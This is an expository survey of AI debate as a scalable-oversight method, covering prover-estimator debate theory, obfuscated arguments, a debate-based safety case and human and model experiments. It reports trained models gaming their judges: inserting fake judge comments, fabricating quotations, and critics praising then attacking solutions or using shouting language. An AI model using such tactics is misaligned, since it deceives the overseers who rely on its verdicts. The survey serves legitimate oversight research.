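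The example depends on Alice knowing no more than Bob. If she knew which part was false, she could pick it, say that 90% was too high and gain 0.9. In an online discussion of the 2025 paper, its defenders said that Alice and Bob have to be similar models, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's context or internal computation. They expected the protocol to fail if Alice were a much stronger model.

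### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has one part for an honest prover and one for a dishonest prover. Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim, and let ρ measure how sensitive Alice's argument is to small errors.

If Alice can correctly answer every question in her own argument and the argument is stable enough for the chosen ρ, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. Bob may lie about the main claim, but at some point either he gives accurate estimates or the judge checks the facts, and the result contradicts his lie. Alice follows the part of the argument where Bob is most wrong, and because the stakes rise as the debate continues, her later gains make up for her earlier losses.

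If Alice is sometimes dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to roughly 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly. With ρ = 4 and five splits, an honest Alice can expect about 0.00024 points a debate. If she answers only 60% of questions correctly, she can expect at most about 0.00015, plus a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. The theorem doesn't require a stable argument for this limit, so Alice can't avoid it by using an unstable one.

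To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who gives every combination of answers the same probability. They look for a test, built from Alice's abilities, that can tell his estimates from the truth, and adjust the estimates to pass it. They repeat this until no such test remains, which takes a limited number of corrections. But each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could train Bob this way. The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but not how to find him.

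He may also need a lot of computation. The bound on how much he needs contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of parts in each split. This factor is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten, so the number of parts has to stay small.

The guarantee covers Alice's average reward over many questions, so a judge can still be wrong about any one of them. For training, the researchers suggest updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he has time to respond to each new strategy. They leave it to future experiments to test whether language models trained this way behave as the theorem predicts.

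### Arguments that small errors can overturn

An argument is ρ-stable if small doubts about its parts can't add up to a much larger doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that these errors change the conclusion must be at most ρ times ε, however the errors are correlated.

If eight of 12 studies found a drug effective, the claim that most of them did fails only if at least two of the eight are wrong. In the worst case, two are always wrong but nobody knows which, so each has a 25% chance of being wrong and the claim always fails. The claim's chance of failing is then four times each study's chance of being wrong, so ρ = 4.

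If a conclusion needs all ten of its parts, ρ is 10. One error is enough to make the conclusion fail, so a 10% chance of error in each part can mean that it always fails. Mathematical proofs often have this form, and so did many of the honest physics arguments.

This gives a dishonest Bob a way to resist a true argument. Suppose Alice splits a true claim into ten true parts, all necessary. As in the earlier example, Bob can say that the main claim is false and exactly one part is wrong. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each part. If Alice splits one of those parts into ten again, he needs to be only one percentage point off on each new part. After five splits, Alice earns only 0.00001 points from the judge's check, about a twenty-fourth of what a stable argument with ρ = 4 would guarantee. Choosing parts at random under the old rules would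 expose a single error about once in 100,000 debates, so the new protocol has little advantage for arguments like this.

So Bob can use the same estimates against an obfuscated argument and an honest one that depends on every part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this and design the protocol to reject both. Alice needs only one stable argument for a true answer, and training should lead her to use it. But there may be true answers for which she knows only unstable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use prover-estimator debate for questions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

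The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who are now co-authors, found the mistake. A revision dated July 2026 uses the overall probability of error in each part instead.

### A safety case that needs stability

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage that research. The developer would train the agent through debate and would have to show that this training rewards correct answers. This requires the debate to reach the same result as a full examination of every argument and counterargument.

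The sketch assumes a protocol in which obfuscated arguments don't win, and relies on prover-estimator debate for this, although the paper on that protocol had not yet come out. It also requires that small errors in the debate don't change the answer. The researchers left the space for evidence of this blank because they didn't yet know how to support it. They argue that the gap affects usefulness more than safety, since the protocol should give no answer when an argument is unstable.

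The sketch still lists avoiding obfuscated arguments as an open problem, and it does not establish whether anyone can build the debaters with a reasonable amount of computation. Prover-estimator debate also has no defence against words that change meaning between parts of an argument, so the sketch suggests combining it with cross-examination.

### Whether the theorem changes the problem

In the online discussion, Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also thought the title was a bit misleading because it refers to "avoiding obfuscation". The July 2026 version still has that title, though its abstract uses the weaker word "mitigate".

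A defender of the protocol replied by asking whether she had already known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, the ability to accept true answers. Someone who had thought it also threatened soundness, the ability to reject false ones, should find the theorem significant. The defender also asked whether she thought the proof that a good enough Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice.

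Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a problem of completeness. A judge can reject false arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but in 2020 she and Christiano had wanted a way to tell those arguments from honest ones that look the same. She didn't think the new protocol solved their examples. The stability condition supports her view, because the protocol can't give a good reward to honest arguments that need every step. Unlike simply ignoring suspicious arguments, though, the theorem gives a precise condition for when an argument is safe from being confused with an obfuscated one, and a scoring system that rewards Alice for finding an argument that meets it.

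Barnes still hoped that obfuscated arguments might turn out to be rare in practice, or that researchers might find a protocol that detects when debaters can find errors quickly. Such a protocol could accept some long, unstable arguments that prover-estimator debate rejects.

Another reader asked what would happen if people always found positively worded claims more likely than negatively worded ones. Because Alice writes the claims, she could then lead the judge into contradictory answers, and Bob would lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. The reply was that this is a big issue that needs more work, since a full examination by biased people could also go wrong.

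Both sides of the exchange wanted experiments. One proposal was to debate whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, with the textbook's proof visible to the debaters but not to the judge. A dishonest debater could present another correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. That would test whether stable arguments exist for questions of research taste, where it isn't clear what independent evidence would look like. Barnes wanted well-trained, well-informed judges who spend time on each debate, and a high fixed standard of accuracy like the one OpenAI had set for its physics debates.

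## What later experiments kept and changed

Most later experimenters kept OpenAI's setup of two debaters and a less informed judge. They changed what the judge lacked, what they compared debate with, and who debated. Until 2024 they mainly tested whether debate helps a judge answer questions. By 2026 several teams were using debate to train language models, as Irving and colleagues had proposed.

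### From a hidden photo to a hidden story

OpenAI's team had briefly tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full. Researchers at New York University turned this into the standard test. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 words, mostly science fiction stories. Because the stories are fictional, the judge can't work out the answers from general knowledge.

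For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. The 194 judges, all Mechanical Turk workers, had 90 seconds to look through a story and choose between two answers. With the story alone, they were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Adding the quotations raised this to 72–74%, and adding the arguments as well lowered it to 68–72%.

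The writers in that experiment never saw each other's arguments, so they could not rebut them. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments. They also chose better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32 people from a pilot, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgement. Judges who saw only the story and the quotations were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

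A year later, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got a much better result from the same set of questions, with judges picking the right answer in 84% of 154 debates. The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student with long experience of Jewish legal argument. Judges saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. After each round, they stated how likely they thought each answer was and could ask questions. They also decided when to end the debate.

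Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. The earlier judges could skim the story, so they may have learned more from that than from the debaters. The earlier debates also had a fixed end, whereas a debater in 2023 could never be sure of having the last word. The 2023 judges could also ask about anything unclear. These changes were all made at once, and the debaters were probably more skilled too, so the results don't show which differences mattered.

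The accuracy figures aren't comparable because the 2022 judges were already right about 70% of the time before they read an argument, whereas in 91% of the 2023 debates the judge started within five percentage points of even odds.

### Quotations in place of pixels

In debates about stories, verified quotations serve the same purpose as revealed pixels did in the photo game. Michael and colleagues let each debater write up to 750 characters a turn, of which 250 could be quotation, and their software highlighted the exact quotations. For debates between language models, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a program that searched the story for every passage a debater claimed to quote. The researchers told the judge to trust only the quotations the program found.

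A judge learns far more from a quoted sentence than from a pixel. In the 2023 experiment, the human debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Quotations also let an opponent counter a common kind of lie, the misleading excerpt, by quoting the lines around it.

Quotations don't settle what a passage means, just as a grey pixel didn't show whether it belonged to an eye. For one story, Parrish and colleagues asked what an alien ship is mainly concerned about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writers arguing for the two answers both quoted the ship saying that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged. The writer defending the right answer said that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The other said that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty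 hunters.

A debater cannot prove by quotation that a story never mentions something, but if the claim is false, an opponent could disprove it by quoting one passage. Similarly, a player of the photo game could disprove a false claim about a colour with a single pixel.

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. They point out that OpenAI had sought out tricky questions and gave its debaters no comparable evidence to quote. Most questions about a short story probably depend on a few passages that a debater can find and show. The result is therefore encouraging for questions where the evidence exists and somebody has to select it, but it is much weaker evidence about long chains of reasoning, where OpenAI's debates had failed.

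### Comparing debate with a single adviser

Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, which OpenAI's experiments had not done. Their consultant argues for the right answer half of the time, and the judge can ask questions for as long as they like. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge can read the same amount in either format.

| Arguing | Format | Sessions | Average rounds | Judge accuracy |
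|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 2.7 | 84% |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 4.0 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 3.8 | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 4.2 | 80% |

With human participants, debates were shorter than consultancies and judges were more accurate. The ten-point gap in accuracy was just large enough to be statistically significant. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the consultant to reveal key evidence that an opponent in a debate would have quoted.

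On average, judges in human consultancies scored worse than if they had answered 50% without consulting anyone. A judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability they finally assigned to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who immediately answered 50% would score −1, while the average was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies.

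Two features of the design may exaggerate the benefit of debate. The team added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, so the participants and their experience differed between the two conditions. Consultancy is also meant as a worst case, because a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, while a model trained on human approval might mislead people only occasionally.

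With GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. A comparison between debate and consultancy therefore depends heavily on how well the consultant can deceive.

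Within a few months, other researchers found the expected advantage for debate when models were the debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) again used stories hidden from the judges and a quotation tool. After reading a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Both kinds of judge did better with debate than with consultancy, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

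### When the judge can read everything

Later in 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind again tested judges who lacked skill rather than information, as in OpenAI's physics debates. They used questions on school mathematics, logic, general knowledge and science, with weaker models as judges. On questions about stories hidden from the judges, they also found debate better than consultancy and consultancy better than no help. On the other questions, debate was slightly better than consultancy, but only one of the four judges did better with debate than alone. More persuasive debaters no longer made judges more accurate. Another group repeated the mathematics test with seven models as debaters and got much the same result.

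Experiments with newer models suggest when debate helps. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate on code, logic and mathematics and found that it beat consultancy once the judge was above a certain level of ability, for example when Claude Opus 4.6 debated and Opus 4.5 judged. Irving and Askell had suspected in 2019 that human judges would show a similar threshold. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the same researchers studied a question closer to training, whether a critic's argument helps a weak judge decide if a stronger model's answer deserves a reward. It helped only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could, so adding an opponent is not enough by itself.

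Other experiments studied judges who started with firm opinions, as Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that people judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change 4% to 10% more accurately with debate than with consultancy. On COVID-19, people with mainstream views gained as much as 15.2%. Sceptics who initially misjudged the claims gained only 4.7%, although they had the most room to improve.

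*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent trial with people. Its 507 participants judged claims about little-known technologies, and about half started with a false belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each participant read a single exchange. Debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy with consultancy changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

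The improvement is statistically significant, but it isn't strong evidence for debate as a method. The debate group began ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. The figures are consistent with 53 correct answers from 92 people, and with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. Results were mixed when models acted as judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall may be due to chance.

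### Training the debaters

The first attempts to train language models to argue used hidden stories too. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an experiment in which two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. The more strongly the judge preferred an argument's answer, the higher the reward for that argument. The researchers also trained the judge on the right answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

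The gain came from the judge's training. Debaters became better at winning, but for any given version of the judge, stronger debaters did not clearly lead to better verdicts. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training the debaters helped. In both experiments, the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so they could measure whether judges became more accurate but not whether the model itself gave better answers, which is the purpose of debate training.

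A project that published a progress update in July 2026 measured a model's own answers. One copy of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and another copy criticised it. Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model from Meta, judged whether the solution was correct without access to the right answers. In a longer version, the proposer could reply and the critic had the last word. For comparison, the researchers trained one model on the judge's verdicts without any critic and another on the right answers.

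The proposer's solutions became more accurate in every case. With the weak judge, both forms of debate did better than training without a critic and worse than training on the right answers. When a copy of Qwen judged, the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones nearly every time.

In the longer debates, the weak judge's verdicts deteriorated sharply after about 50 steps because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to call a solution correct in its first message and attack it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. The proposer still kept improving, perhaps because a better solution was slightly more likely to be accepted.

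The researchers blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic only for getting solutions rejected, whether or not they were wrong, and always let it speak last. They suggested penalising criticism that the proposer can show to be baseless, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time, as OpenAI's structured format did. They did only one training run per condition and put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the comparison. They present their results as an early sign that debate training can work.

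### A larger training experiment at Google DeepMind

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., August 2026) reported a similar experiment with stronger models and harder problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. Reward hacking means earning that reward by exploiting the judging model's mistakes. In the experiment, Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved mathematics problems, and Bob, the same model with a different prompt, argued that the solution was wrong. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fixed.

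Without Bob, Alice soon learned to deceive the judge by adding fake comments from the judge or Bob to her solutions. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her reward kept rising, while her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

With Bob, her accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the right answers gave 77.3%, which is 4.7 points above the 72.6% baseline. Debate recovered 2.1 of those points, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. Where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked or when to stop training.

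This result depends on a rule that capped Bob's criticism at 50 to 150 words, depending on the run. In early tests without a cap, his messages kept getting longer, the judge sided with him on almost every problem, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will normally learn to fool the judge unless something restrains it. However, the cap may leave Bob too little room to explain a subtle mistake.

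Another experiment used a weaker judge, which couldn't reason before answering and had fewer than 50 words for its verdict. Bob then made up quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that she had misread the problem. The software that checks quotations in debates about stories would have caught the invented quotations. Letting Alice reply raised her accuracy a great deal, close to what she had reached with the normal judge, where a reply made no difference.

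In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that they keep only Alice's first answer after training, so it doesn't matter to them if Bob lies. They compare him to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case available, true or not. This differs from 2018, when Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would find honesty the best strategy. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also admit that Bob fell short of a good lawyer. Besides pointing out mistakes, he used bold type and capital letters to demand that the judge rule against Alice.

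Researchers disagree on whether Bob needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did no training and instead used a method much like the search in the digit experiment. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism, and a weak judge scored the results. Choosing the solutions the judge scored highest stood in for training Alice, and choosing the most damaging criticisms stood in for training Bob.

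On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic prevented this. Picking the critic's best attacks made no detectable difference compared with taking them at random, so an ordinary critic seemed to be enough. By contrast, in early tests by Kenton and colleagues, critics that didn't learn alongside Alice did no better than having no critic.

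The two findings may be compatible. A search starts over on each question, but a model in training can learn a trick that works on all of them, such as impersonating the judge, and a critic that never changes may fail to expose it. Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions, too few to reliably detect a small benefit.

### What happened to OpenAI's rules

The structured format that OpenAI developed for physics has had little direct use since. Michael and colleagues went back to free text and had the judge decide based on the whole exchange. The research plan behind Anthropic's experiments also rejected a tree of claims in favor of a single conversation, which was thought to be less fragile, and accepted that some questions would then take a great deal of work to settle or be impossible to settle. The judge can leave the debate undecided if neither side makes a complete case. This stops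 obfuscated arguments from winning, but it also stops long honest ones.

Debaters writing free text can still fail to address each other's arguments. In 21% of the human debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not responded to the other side.

Michael and colleagues also dropped the rule that a debater caught in one lie loses the debate. Their honest debaters sometimes misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose because lying seemed the best way to win. The judges still tended to rule against anyone they caught in an obvious lie. Irving and colleagues had designed the rule for debaters at the end of training, who would no longer make such mistakes.

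Later experiments kept precommitment only in part. When experimenters assign the answers, they commit both debaters in advance. In the newer mathematics debates, only the proposer commits to an answer, and the critic can attack it on any grounds, much as the dishonest debater could in the digit games without precommitment.

Recursion remains mainly in theoretical work such as prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under that protocol on questions about long texts. Although they matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, they present the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives. Arcadia Alignment's planned subjects include protocols that reward splitting a problem into simpler claims.

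None of the experiments in this section used cross-examination, which is surprising because the debaters are now models that researchers can copy. Ambiguity is still a problem. Carro and colleagues worried that two models might word their claims so loosely that both said the same thing, so they told each debater to keep to one general position throughout. Their rules include no way to expose a debater who ignores that instruction.

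### A fixed target or a better baseline

OpenAI had wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time. Most later experimenters have instead asked whether debate beats some alternative by a statistically significant margin. In the 2025 online discussion of prover-estimator debate, Barnes called for well-trained judges and a standard of "very high reliability", partly as an objection to this approach. Showing a modest difference takes many debates, so experimenters can spend only a little on each one, and the judges make quick decisions about shallow arguments.

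One participant in the discussion agreed that OpenAI's work had met a higher standard than some of the work that followed. Another said that later experiments had been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments, and wanted new question sets designed to elicit them.

The errors in the 2023 debates support Barnes's point about judges. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had missed a clear argument from the honest side. In 25%, they had stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a lie. The two best judges, both members of the research team, were right in all 36 debates they judged. Even allowing for luck, that suggests accuracy above 90%, although picking the best judges after seeing the results biases that estimate upward.

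Testing a target that high also requires nearly perfect questions. The 2023 debaters thought the official answer was wrong or arguable about one time in eight. Michael and colleagues estimated from this that no judge could expect to score much above 92.5%. With such questions, an experimenter could barely distinguish a method that meets the target from a flawless one.

A baseline is useful because a target accuracy alone can't show what debate contributes. If judges reach 90% with debate and 89% without it, the opponent adds almost nothing. Comparing debate with consultancy can show how much the opponent adds, as long as the experiment is big enough. An experimenter needs about 260 sessions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 84% and 74%. Michael and colleagues had 154 and 96, which took seven months to collect.

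Larger trials don't resolve Barnes's other concern, whether the dishonest debaters are any good. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed a winning dishonest strategy or given up on it too early. They thought that finding such strategies might require training models to look for them. The critics in the 2026 experiments found one, consisting largely of shouting, without being asked to look for it.
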